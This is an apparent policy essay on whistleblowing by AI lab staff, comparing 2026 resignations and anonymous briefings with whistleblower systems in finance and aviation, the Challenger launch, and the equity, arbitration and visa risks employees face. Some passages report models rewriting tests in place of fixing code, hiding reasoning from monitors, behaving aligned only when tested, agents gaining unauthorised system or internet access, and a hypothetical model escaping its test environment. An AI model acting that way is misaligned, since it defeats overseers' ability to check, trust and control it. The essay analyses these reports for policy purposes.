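Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a resignation letter that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises". Gizmodo mocked the letter for leaving these perils mostly undefined. The quoted passage is a very broad judgement about risk and contains nothing that a regulator or Anthropic's board could investigate.

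Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she argued that advertising based on people's private conversations could be used to manipulate them. Her objection was also a judgement about risk, but it concerned a particular product decision. Because OpenAI had already announced the advertisements, she could criticise them without revealing a secret.

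### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but not fake.

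In his post, Coxon mostly gave his judgement of the risk and complained about the culture. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down for the press. This was the closest he came to a new fact, but an outsider could not have checked it from the post alone.

Two of his colleagues still at Anthropic then backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making AI that is far smarter than people act as people intend) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are.

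Hubinger's admission is more useful than Coxon's general warning because Hubinger was describing the state of his own field at his own company. A legislator could ask Anthropic what it would need to see before training a superintelligent model without such a plan.

By September 10, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that it left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. That is a fair criticism of a warning meant to change policy, but someone who has just left a lab may be unable to describe the evidence that would make it more specific.

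Daniel Selsam of OpenAI published a more technical warning that month. He argued that models were becoming so good at recognising tests that researchers were losing the ability to see how models behave when they think nobody is watching. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) quotes his prediction that models "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not". An independent evaluator could investigate that claim without Selsam having to disclose a secret.

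### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for three and a half years, announced his departure in The Atlantic on October 3. He called the company's culture "broken" and argued that AI labs need safety standards like those of nuclear power plants. He also wrote that safety controls fail repeatedly across the industry, according to iHeart's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and cited a pause in training its most advanced models.

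The essay was mainly a complaint about culture. Such complaints are hard to prove, but a safety specialist is well placed to notice if colleagues treat failures as normal. The public also had some evidence by then, because OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites and other companies' systems.

### The anonymous accounts in November

The November 24 Axios report by Mills (2026), based on more than two dozen anonymous sources, described staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some of these employees thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The report also described a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

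Mills gives a technical reason for the concern. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and receives rewards for passing tests. A more capable model can find more ways to cheat, including ways to get around safety controls. For example, a model rewarded when a program passes its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program.

The companies did not dispute these accounts in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Both replies concern precautions, so they don't settle whether the sources were right about the models.

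These accounts contained more new information than the resignations did. The public already knew that the labs had powerful unreleased models, because one had proved the Riemann hypothesis and another had helped hack Hugging Face. The accounts added that models were hiding their reasoning from monitors and that staff had lost confidence in releasing them. But the article doesn't identify the models, give test results, or specify how many of the sources worked at each lab or what share of employees "many" means.

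### How the forms of warning compare

| | Open petition | Named resignation | Anonymous briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Strong when many colleagues and executives sign | The employer can no longer dismiss the person, but could sue over secrets | Good, unless the details point to a few people |
| Credibility | Many named insiders agree on one text | A known person has given up a job and can answer questions | Depends on the reporter's checks and the number of sources |
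| Detail | Very little | Opinions and public facts, unless the person risks a lawsuit | Potentially the most, but readers cannot check it |

Suppose a researcher knows that a new model escaped from its test environment twice in one week and that managers ordered training to continue. Signing a petition about the pace of AI would reveal none of this. If the researcher resigned, they could say that they no longer trusted the company to stop when it should. People might well believe someone who had given up a good salary, but describing the two escapes would probably break a confidentiality agreement.

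The researcher could instead tell a reporter about both escapes, and the reporter could look for a colleague to confirm them. But if only six people knew, publishing the number of escapes and the week they happened would help managers identify the source. The reporter might write only that the model had been difficult to contain, which is about as specific as Mills's article. California's SB 53 could protect the researcher for taking the full evidence to the Attorney General, but not for taking it to a reporter or publishing it after resigning.

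A named warning is more believable when the person giving it has given something up. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. This counters the suspicion that talk of dangerous AI is really advertising for powerful AI, though it doesn't make his forecast correct.

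Readers have more reason to believe Mills's anonymous sources because Hubinger and Marks had already expressed similar fears under their own names.

### What changed afterwards

Both labs announced pauses in training in 2026, and Nolan writes that these were partly a response to staff concerns. But the petition is unlikely to have caused OpenAI's earlier pause. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced it, and Zvi was already discussing it the day after the petition appeared. OpenAI's later pause began on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Robinson's essay came out two weeks after that.

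On September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, Altman promised outside evaluators more access. NPR describes the promise as a response to safety concerns and notes that OpenAI was following Anthropic. Coxon may have added to the pressure, but the hacks and Anthropic's example are at least as plausible as causes.

There is better evidence that Coxon influenced a politician. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders publicly agreed with Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But Sanders had already called for AI regulation and might have proposed the bill anyway.

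Staff may have had more effect through their bargaining power than through any public statement. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which relays an Axios report, cites Greg Brockman's decision to drop plans for an additional $25 million in political spending as an example of researchers' influence. Some leading researchers have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that has paid so much to recruit them will try hard to keep them. This gives them leverage that a junior tester who finds a fault in a model does not have.

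The petition's request was addressed to the US government. One reader of Zvi's post doubted it would work, arguing that open letters from employees succeed when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are useful because they help officials justify acting. So far the first reader seems closer to right. After Amodei published an essay in September calling for the whole industry to pace itself, President Trump called the idea of a slowdown a "HOAX". The White House accord that Brockman signed later that month dealt with outside auditors, and by early December there was no public sign of the international effort the petition's signatories had requested.

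## What whistleblowing has achieved in finance and aviation

AI staff have been warning the public for only a few years, and it is hard to tell what their warnings have changed. Finance and aviation have much longer records. Economists have studied thousands of lawsuits that whistleblowers brought over fraud, and pilots in the United States have been sending NASA confidential reports of their own mistakes since 1976.

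### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) identified who had revealed each reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19%, more than any other group. Industry regulators revealed 16%, the media and auditors 14% each, and the SEC 6%. People whose job was to look for fraud found 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on auditing, and slightly more than half afterwards.

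A later version of the study counts the cases differently. According to Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010), companies' own governance detected 64 of 216 frauds. Employees detected 17% of the other 152, slightly more than short sellers, who make money when a share price falls. That is about 26 cases, or 12% of all 216. On either count, employees exposed a lot of fraud, but not most of it.

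Dyck and colleagues also examined whether financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the government and keep between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. Healthcare companies are especially exposed to these suits because many of them bill public programmes. In the journal version, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. The 2007 version found no increase in frivolous suits where rewards were available. The comparison suggests that rewards encourage reporting, but healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways. For example, a clerk who enters billing codes may be better placed to notice fraud than a clerk at an energy trader.

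All these percentages describe frauds that somebody discovered. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated how many stay hidden by comparing former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, with other companies. After Andersen collapsed, its former clients faced much closer scrutiny, so frauds already under way were more likely to surface there. From the difference, the researchers concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and they regard their estimate of the hidden share as a minimum. Some employees presumably knew about the hidden frauds and kept quiet, but no study of detected cases can count them.

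### What happens when rewards rise

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides better evidence that rewards cause more reporting. The researchers examined more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits from 1994 to 2012, a period when three federal appeals court rulings made whistleblowing more lucrative in some parts of the country, for example by increasing the damages or penalties a company might have to pay. A ruling binds only the lower courts in its own region, so the researchers could compare changes there with changes elsewhere over the same period. The rulings were also less likely than new legislation to be a response to a wave of fraud, which would have made the effect of the rewards hard to isolate.

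After the rulings, the affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department, which investigates each claim before deciding whether to join the case, spent 36.5% longer on the average investigation. The share of cases it joined rose by 3.2% and the share that settled by 3%. Dey and colleagues conclude that the additional information was valuable, because investigators could have dismissed worthless claims quickly.

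Investigations may also have taken longer because the department had more cases and no more staff. And since the rulings raised penalties or gave whistleblowers more leverage in negotiations, companies may have settled cases they would previously have fought. But the department joined a larger share of cases, which would be unlikely if larger rewards had mainly attracted people with nothing to report.

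Critics of rewards also worry that employees will skip their company's own reporting system and go straight to the government for the money. Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who had reported internally first. But according to the whistleblowers' lawsuits, most companies ignored the internal reports, 10% tried to cover up the problem and only 6% opened an internal investigation. The companies had fired more than a third of the whistleblowers, and only 21% of the cases involved no retaliation. These are one side's allegations, and an employee whose company listened and fixed the problem would have had little reason to sue.

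The researchers then followed up to 1,168 whistleblowers through public records and compared them with people of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same companies. The whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 lower, even ten years later. This estimate is rough because the records gave only the median income of each person's neighbourhood, and someone whose pay falls may not move. The average whistleblower could also expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years. The researchers found no meaningful difference in divorces or trouble with the law.

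Outcomes looked worse in an earlier and much smaller sample from Dyck and colleagues, in which 82% of 17 named employees said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. The two findings are compatible. Retaliation seems to be common, but many people recover from it, particularly if they are paid.

### Whether accused companies behave better

Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* examined how companies behaved after an employee accused them. According to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, the sample consisted of 317 public companies whose employees filed retaliation complaints with the Labor Department between 2003 and 2010. Compared with similar companies that had faced no such complaint, the accused companies misreported their finances less and became less aggressive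 about avoiding tax. The effect lasted at least two years after the year of the complaint.

Wilde's sample leaves out whistleblowers who suffered no retaliation or never complained about it. The result could also reflect timing, because a company tends to attract complaints when its accounts are at their worst, and they are then likely to improve anyway. The comparison with similar companies reduces this problem but does not remove it.

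*Whistle-Blowing*, a study of employees' public allegations of financial misconduct, found that share prices fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market over five days, and by 7.3% when managers were accused of manipulating earnings. For a company worth $10 billion, those falls would be $280 million and $730 million. Managers who think an employee might speak therefore have a strong reason to behave well, but an equally strong reason to stop the employee from speaking.

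Reward laws may also affect companies that nobody has accused. Heemin Lee of Baruch College found that these laws can help deter fraud, according to Chicago Booth. Lee compared companies that became subject to state versions of the False Claims Act, or to the SEC's programme, with other companies.

Most employees who report a problem never go outside the company, so the studies above don't cover them. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses records of more than a million internal reports from a firm that runs hotlines for over 900 publicly traded US companies. Companies that received more reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. An increase of one standard deviation in reports, roughly the gap between a typical company and one whose employees use its hotline heavily, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending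 lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

The hotlines may not have caused this. A company with decent managers probably has staff who trust its hotline and also gives people fewer reasons to sue. Still, if a lab ever publishes its figures, a large number of internal reports is more likely to be a good sign than a bad one.

### How the SEC pays for information

Congress created the SEC's reward programme in 2010. By the end of September 2023, the agency had awarded almost $2 billion to nearly 400 people, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*.

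A whistleblower qualifies for an award by voluntarily giving the SEC original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The award is between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects. If 30% is no more than $5 million and the whistleblower has done nothing wrong, the SEC normally pays the full 30%. So if a company pays $12 million, a whistleblower who has been reasonably helpful should get $3.6 million. If it pays $100 million, the SEC chooses an award between $10 million and $30 million.

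The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how the agency decides the size of whistleblower awards. The agency pays more for important information, for help during the investigation, such as identifying witnesses, and for using the company's own reporting system. It pays less to people who delayed unreasonably, took part in the misconduct or interfered with the company's internal reporting. In fiscal year 2025, it cut eight awards for delay and four for involvement in the wrongdoing. When several whistleblowers contribute to a case, they share the award.

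Most people who apply for an SEC whistleblower award get nothing. In fiscal 2025 the SEC made awards to 48 people and refused 275. It also received about 27,000 tips, although two individuals sent roughly 12,000 of them. An agency that invites tips from everyone needs staff to sort them, and a new office for AI would too.

SEC whistleblower awards fell from $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (Sadoudi, 2026). Part of the fall is due to chance, since a single award of $279 million made up nearly half of the 2023 total. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 people in fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30. Smoak's law firm, which represents whistleblowers, thinks the agency still supports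 the programme but has become stingier.

SEC whistleblower awards come from a fund replenished by lawbreakers' penalties, so the programme costs taxpayers little, but whistleblowers' income depends on how much enforcement the agency pursues. The SEC brought 456 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025, according to Orrick's *SEC releases fiscal year 2025 enforcement results* (2026), and 348 in fiscal 2026, when it obtained about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Awards follow penalties with a delay, so if this decline continues, there will be less money for future awards. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower had identified key witnesses and saved the staff a lot of time, but there was no money to pay out because awards are a percentage of what the SEC collects, and it had collected nothing from the defendants.

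### Confidential reports from pilots

The Aviation Safety Reporting System offers no money. It grew out of a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too soon and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

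The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, first tried to collect safety reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has expertise in aviation and no power to punish pilots, took over the job with FAA funding. Air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and dispatchers can report too, and by the late 2010s the system was receiving roughly 100,000 reports a year.

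A pilot landing at night might mistake a taxiway's lights for the runway's, line up with the taxiway, and climb away at the last moment. The pilot can report this to NASA, giving a name and phone number on a detachable strip. At least two analysts with aviation experience read the report, and one may phone to ask what the lights looked like. NASA then returns the strip to the pilot as proof of the report and keeps no record of who sent it. Before adding the report to a public database, the analysts remove names and remove or generalize other details, such as dates, that could identify someone.

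If the analysts think the lights are a hazard, NASA sends an alert to the FAA, the airport or anyone else who could fix them. NASA does not investigate the hazard itself and cannot order the airport to do anything. Other pilots may read about the mistake in NASA's monthly newsletter.

The FAA promises not to use the report against the pilot. If it learns of the mistake another way, such as from the control tower, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension as long as the pilot sent the report within ten days. The mistake must have been accidental and must not show that the pilot is unfit to fly, and the pilot must have no other violation in the previous five years. The promise does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached. The promise also binds only the FAA, so an airline that finds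 out for itself can still discipline the pilot.

Nobody knows how many accidents the system has prevented. US airline travel has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and radar have all improved as well. Reporting is voluntary, so 50 reports of taxiway confusion in a year don't measure how often it happens. The system's clearest achievement is that tens of thousands of people a year describe their own errors to a government body, which they were unwilling to do when the reports went to their regulator.

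### The Challenger launch

A warning can reach the right people in time and still fail. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the boosters, and the engineers feared that the cold would make them too stiff to seal quickly. After the coldest previous launch, at 53°F, they had found that hot gas had leaked past one of the seals. The forecast for the night before Challenger's launch was well below freezing.

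NASA's managers challenged the evidence, which had a weakness because gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F. One of them asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for a few minutes to talk privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went through their case again without success. A senior executive told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers in the room decided to recommend the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

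The Thiokol engineers needed someone with the authority to act on what they said. Nobody had stopped them from speaking, so they did not need a hotline or anonymity. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster found that the NASA officials who gave final approval had never heard about Thiokol's original advice. A way to bypass the managers on the call and reach those officials directly might have saved the crew. A report to an outside regulator would probably have arrived too late.

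Boisjoly later testified that NASA in effect asked the engineers to prove that the launch would fail, when normally they had to show that it was safe. They had too little data from cold launches to prove either, so the outcome depended on which one they were asked to prove.

The Challenger case is famous because the engineers turned out to be right. Managers in every risky industry sometimes overrule a warning and nothing goes wrong, but few people write about those decisions. Challenger is good evidence that managers may not act on a warning even when the channel for raising it works, but one disaster cannot show how often managers are wrong to overrule their engineers.

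### What AI could borrow

Fraud is unusually well suited to reward programmes because a statute defines it, an agency can check a company's accounts against the statute, and the fine pays for the reward. The AI warnings most similar to fraud reports are those about broken rules, such as a skipped safety test, which an investigator can check against the lab's records.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be slightly too small to earn a whistleblower any award under the SEC's rules. Even if it qualified, a 30% award would be $300,000, much less than the equity Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. With the much larger fines that Gitau and colleagues propose, a whistleblower at a big lab could receive $10 million or more.

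Even then, a programme like the SEC's would pay only after a company had broken the law and an agency had won its case. If a tester's early warning persuaded a lab to repair a model's safeguards before release, that would be the best outcome for everyone else, but the tester would get no reward because there would be no violation to fine. Beri and Baker advise that a government AI programme should pay whistleblowers. This would work better with a second source of money, and with someone able to judge which warnings had been useful.

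Aviation's system fits another group of AI reports, those about near misses at labs, such as when a firewall blocks an agent's attempt to reach the internet, or a monitor misses a forbidden action that an engineer later notices by luck. Possibly nobody broke a rule, and the engineer may be partly to blame. Other labs train their models in similar ways and could learn from the incident, just as TWA's pilots could have learned from United's.

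The source of a report would be harder to hide in AI than in aviation. A near miss over Ohio could involve any of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a description of the incident might identify the company or reveal how it builds them. An AI version of NASA's office would have to obscure more details, which would make its alerts less useful. AI engineers would also need a different kind of immunity. They have no licence for a regulator to suspend, and they fear their employer, so the lab would have to promise not to punish them for honest mistakes they report promptly.

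Neither system helps much with forecasts. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic estimated the chance of AI killing everyone, there were no financial accounts or database of similar cases to check his figure against. Thiokol's engineers were forecasting the next morning's flight of a rocket that had flown 24 times, and they still couldn't convince the people they were warning. A lab's board can prepare by deciding before a dispute begins which results would stop a release, and by requiring managers to show that a model is safe enough instead of asking a worried tester to prove that it isn't.

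## What AI employees risk: equity, careers and visas

Warning about a danger at a frontier lab mostly benefits other people, but the employee who gives the warning usually bears the consequences. How serious these are depends on the employee's shares, savings, job prospects and immigration status, so two colleagues who know about the same failed test may face very different risks.

### Unvested shares and pay

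Frontier labs pay staff much of their income in equity, and an employee who loses the job normally forfeits any equity that hasn't vested. A company can withhold unvested equity without the kind of unusual clause OpenAI needed to threaten vested equity. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook (now Meta), lost 13,167 unvested share units when the company dismissed her in 2017, according to her complaint in *Sarah Wynn-Williams v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Her lawyers value them at about $8 million today, though they were worth far less when she was dismissed.

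Suppose a researcher has $2 million in equity, $1.2 million of it unvested, and would lose $500,000 in pay while looking for a comparable job. If reporting a danger brings a 10% chance of losing all of this, the expected loss is 10% of $2.5 million, or $250,000. With no reward for reporting, the researcher's only benefit is a clear conscience.

A binding guarantee for vested shares would reduce the possible loss to $1.7 million and the expected cost to $170,000. If the researcher had a one-in-five chance of receiving a reward, it would need to be $850,000 to cover that expected cost.

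These figures probably understate how much the risk matters to someone whose savings are mostly in one company. Many people would give up somewhat more than a tenth of their savings to avoid a 10% chance of losing them all.

### Who decides when staff can sell

In June 2024, a month after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI said it would no longer force former staff to sell their equity back at fair market value, according to Newsio (2024). It also said it would no longer bar people who had joined competitors from taking part in share sales.

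Someone forced to sell equity at a fair price still misses any later growth. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $80 billion in early 2024 to about $500 billion in October 2025. Ignoring dilution from new shares, someone forced to sell a unit for $100 in early 2024 would have missed a gain of $525.

OpenAI kept one advantage for current employees, who have priority when staff and former staff offer more equity than investors want to buy. If current employees offered $800 million of equity, former employees offered $400 million and investors wanted $1 billion, current employees could sell all of theirs and former employees only half. This makes resigning in protest a little more expensive.

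OpenAI opened its 2025 share sale to current and former employees who had spent at least two years at the company, according to Fortune (2025). A researcher dismissed after 18 months could therefore have had vested equity and no way to sell it.

A company eventually loses this power after it goes public. Staff usually cannot sell their shares during a lock-up period after the listing. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so a standard 180-day lock-up would last until about mid-May 2027.

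Even after a lock-up ends, insider-trading law forbids people to sell shares based on important information that the public doesn't have, so a tester who knows about a serious undisclosed accident cannot sell before warning the public. If the warning then lowered the share price by 2.8%, the average fall after employees publicly alleged financial misconduct at other companies, a tester with $2 million in shares would lose $56,000, much less than the amount at risk in the hypothetical case above. Listing also gives Anthropic's staff the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

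### Lawsuits and private arbitration

Someone who takes confidential evidence to a reporter may face a claim for breach of contract, and the legal fees can be ruinous before the case is decided. Even employees who could eventually recover their fees under SB 53 need savings or a lawyer willing to wait for payment. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

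Many employment contracts send disputes to arbitration. Arbitration can be quick and cheap, and an employee with a small claim over unpaid wages may prefer it. But there is no jury, the hearings are usually private, and courts rarely overturn the result. Meta's case against Wynn-Williams shows that a company can also use arbitration to restrict what a former employee says.

Wynn-Williams signed a severance agreement two weeks after Meta dismissed her. It banned "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company and required disputes to go to arbitration. Meta argues that she agreed to this when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. She says she signed under duress, because she needed health insurance for herself and two young children and wanted to recover more than $300,000 in business expenses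 she had paid with her own money.

Wynn-Williams's memoir, *Careless People*, was due out in the United States on March 11, 2025. Meta began arbitration on March 7 and asked for an emergency ruling. The hearing took place on publication day without her. She says Meta had notified her only at an old email address it knew she didn't use. The next day the emergency arbitrator ruled that Meta was likely to win its contract claim and would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an order, as KQED reported. He could not stop the publisher, because it had not signed the agreement, but he ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book and criticising Meta, whether or not she believed her criticism was true.

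Meta would have found this much harder to get from a court. US courts very rarely forbid speech before deciding that it is unlawful. A company that sues for defamation loses if the statements were true, but truth is generally no defence to a claim that someone broke a promise not to criticise. According to Wynn-Williams's complaint, the arbitrator made no findings about what the book said, and Meta has never sued her for defamation.

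The emergency order still applied when Wynn-Williams gave a lecture in London on November 26, according to Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*. The arbitrator now handling the case scheduled the full hearing for October 2026, 19 months after the order.

Meta is also claiming $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement, so 20 critical remarks could cost Wynn-Williams $1 million. In March 2026 it asked the arbitrator to add $1,500 for each alleged violation of the order, plus legal fees and any income from the events concerned. Wynn-Williams says she never mentioned Meta or the book at those events. The arbitrator postponed a decision, but said Wynn-Williams would probably violate the order by appearing at an event where she knew the book would be on sale. At the Hay Festival in May she "sat in silence on stage for the entire hour-long event", according to her court declaration,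 quoted in Blueprint for Free Speech's *Blueprint prize winner fights her gag order in court*.

*Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an essay in which the former employee, Wynn-Williams, describes rehearsing sentences and worrying which word will bring the next legal letter. A current employee who reads that may decide to say nothing.

Meta calls the book's allegations false and says it dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour. According to Slashdot, Meta said in 2025 that she had not had to pay anything under the agreement. The book became a number one New York Times bestseller despite the order. Her disclosures were mostly about social media and harassment, but a lab with the same two clauses in its exit agreement could try to use them against someone who said its models were unsafe.

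A tester dismissed for reporting a dangerous model might find it harder to escape arbitration than Wynn-Williams. She relies partly on a 2022 federal law that lets people take sexual harassment disputes to court, and the tester would usually have no harassment to allege. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports* (2025) describes how a former Meta employee failed to use that law for a retaliation claim because a judge found that his suit did not adequately allege harassment.

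California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, forbids exit agreements that stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. It may not protect someone who discloses a danger that involves no unlawful act. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would limit forced arbitration of workers' retaliation claims, but a company might still be able to take a worker to arbitration for breach of contract over remarks to a journalist.

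### Careers in a small industry

Only a few companies train frontier models, so a researcher who falls out with two of them has few places left to do the same work. Recruiters also rely on references and what former colleagues think. A manager who tells a friend at another lab that someone is "difficult" may leave no written evidence. The federal bill would expressly ban blacklisting, as AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) notes, but a rejected applicant will rarely learn about the conversation.

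A safety researcher who leaves a lab also loses access to unreleased models, internal test results and large amounts of computing power. University researchers can study models with downloadable weights, but someone who specialises in monitoring the strongest systems needs access to those systems. After a year away, much of what they know may be out of date.

Many safety staff joined a lab because they thought they could make its AI less dangerous. They may reasonably believe they can do more by staying and arguing than by making one public accusation. Staying also protects their income, which makes it hard for them to be sure why they believe this.

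Loyalty to colleagues can discourage reporting as much as ambition can. Reporting a skipped test may get friends into trouble or delay a product that the whole team has spent months building. An anonymous channel doesn't remove that discomfort, because the reporter still has to work with the same people.

Staff in California have some freedom to change labs, because the state generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. English courts enforce such contracts if they are reasonable, so a Google DeepMind researcher in London might have to wait several months before starting at another lab.

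### Visas and green cards

Foreign staff who lose their jobs can also lose the right to live in the country. The think tank MacroPolo examined where researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 had studied. Among top researchers working at US institutions, 38% had a first degree from China and 37% from the United States. These figures are only a rough guide to the frontier labs, because they include university researchers and some people with foreign degrees are now US citizens.

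The H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, lets people work only for an employer that has petitioned for them. If the job ends, they have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. They have less time if their permission to stay expires sooner. They can start a new job only after the next employer files a petition, but they don't have to wait for approval. The 60-day limit also applies to the O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability that some AI researchers hold.

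An engineer on a work visa who was dismissed on March 2 would have 60 days, until May 1, to find another legal way to stay in the United States or leave. If the federal whistleblower bill were law and the engineer complained to the Department of Labor on the day of the dismissal, the case could not normally move to federal court until August 29. The department could order the company to reinstate the engineer sooner, but perhaps not within the 60 days. The engineer could continue the case from abroad, but would already have had to move and perhaps take children out of school.

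Dismissal can also disrupt an application for permanent residence (a green card). Usually, the employer first shows that it could not find a suitable American worker, then files a petition. The worker then waits in a queue before filing a final application. The wait depends on the worker's country of birth and can last more than a decade for people born in India.

If the employee loses the job before the government approves the employer's green card petition, they usually have to start again. Once 180 days have passed since approval, the old employer can no longer undo the approval by withdrawing the petition. The worker generally keeps their place in the queue, though a new employer must repeat most of the paperwork. Once the final green card application has been pending for 180 days, the worker can move to a similar job without that paperwork being repeated. These waiting periods could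 give an employee who discovers a danger a strong reason to keep quiet for months.

The most accomplished researchers can sometimes petition for a green card without an employer's sponsorship, which gives a lab less power over them. They still need permission to work while they wait.

Visa fees can make it harder for dismissed researchers to return to the United States. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, initially for a year. The immigration service later said that the payment did not apply to people who changed employers without leaving. A dismissed researcher who found a sponsor within 60 days could therefore avoid it, but one who had to go home might need an employer willing to pay. A small evaluation group, where a critic of the labs might prefer to work, might not be able to afford the payment as easily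 as a frontier lab could.

Family members often depend on the employee's immigration status. When Facebook dismissed Wynn-Williams, it was paying for her application to become a US citizen, according to her complaint, and her British husband was relying on her citizenship for his own permanent residence. She now lives in the United Kingdom.

### What insiders say

There is little evidence about how AI staff weigh these risks. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, AIWI's survey of frontier-lab employees confirmed that many know little about their company's reporting system, and found that about half were not confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious concern. It is unclear how many people answered, and the sample may be skewed in the same way as AIWI's interviews.

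Uncertainty, as well as fear, may keep employees silent. A researcher who cannot tell whether a strange test result is dangerous needs expert advice more than a legal fund.

AIWI has also compiled cases of people at AI labs and other large technology companies who spoke out. Six gave their names and 16 stayed anonymous. AIWI found that anonymous accounts had far overtaken named ones within a year. Fear of punishment could explain this, but so could reporters' growing interest in AI labs.

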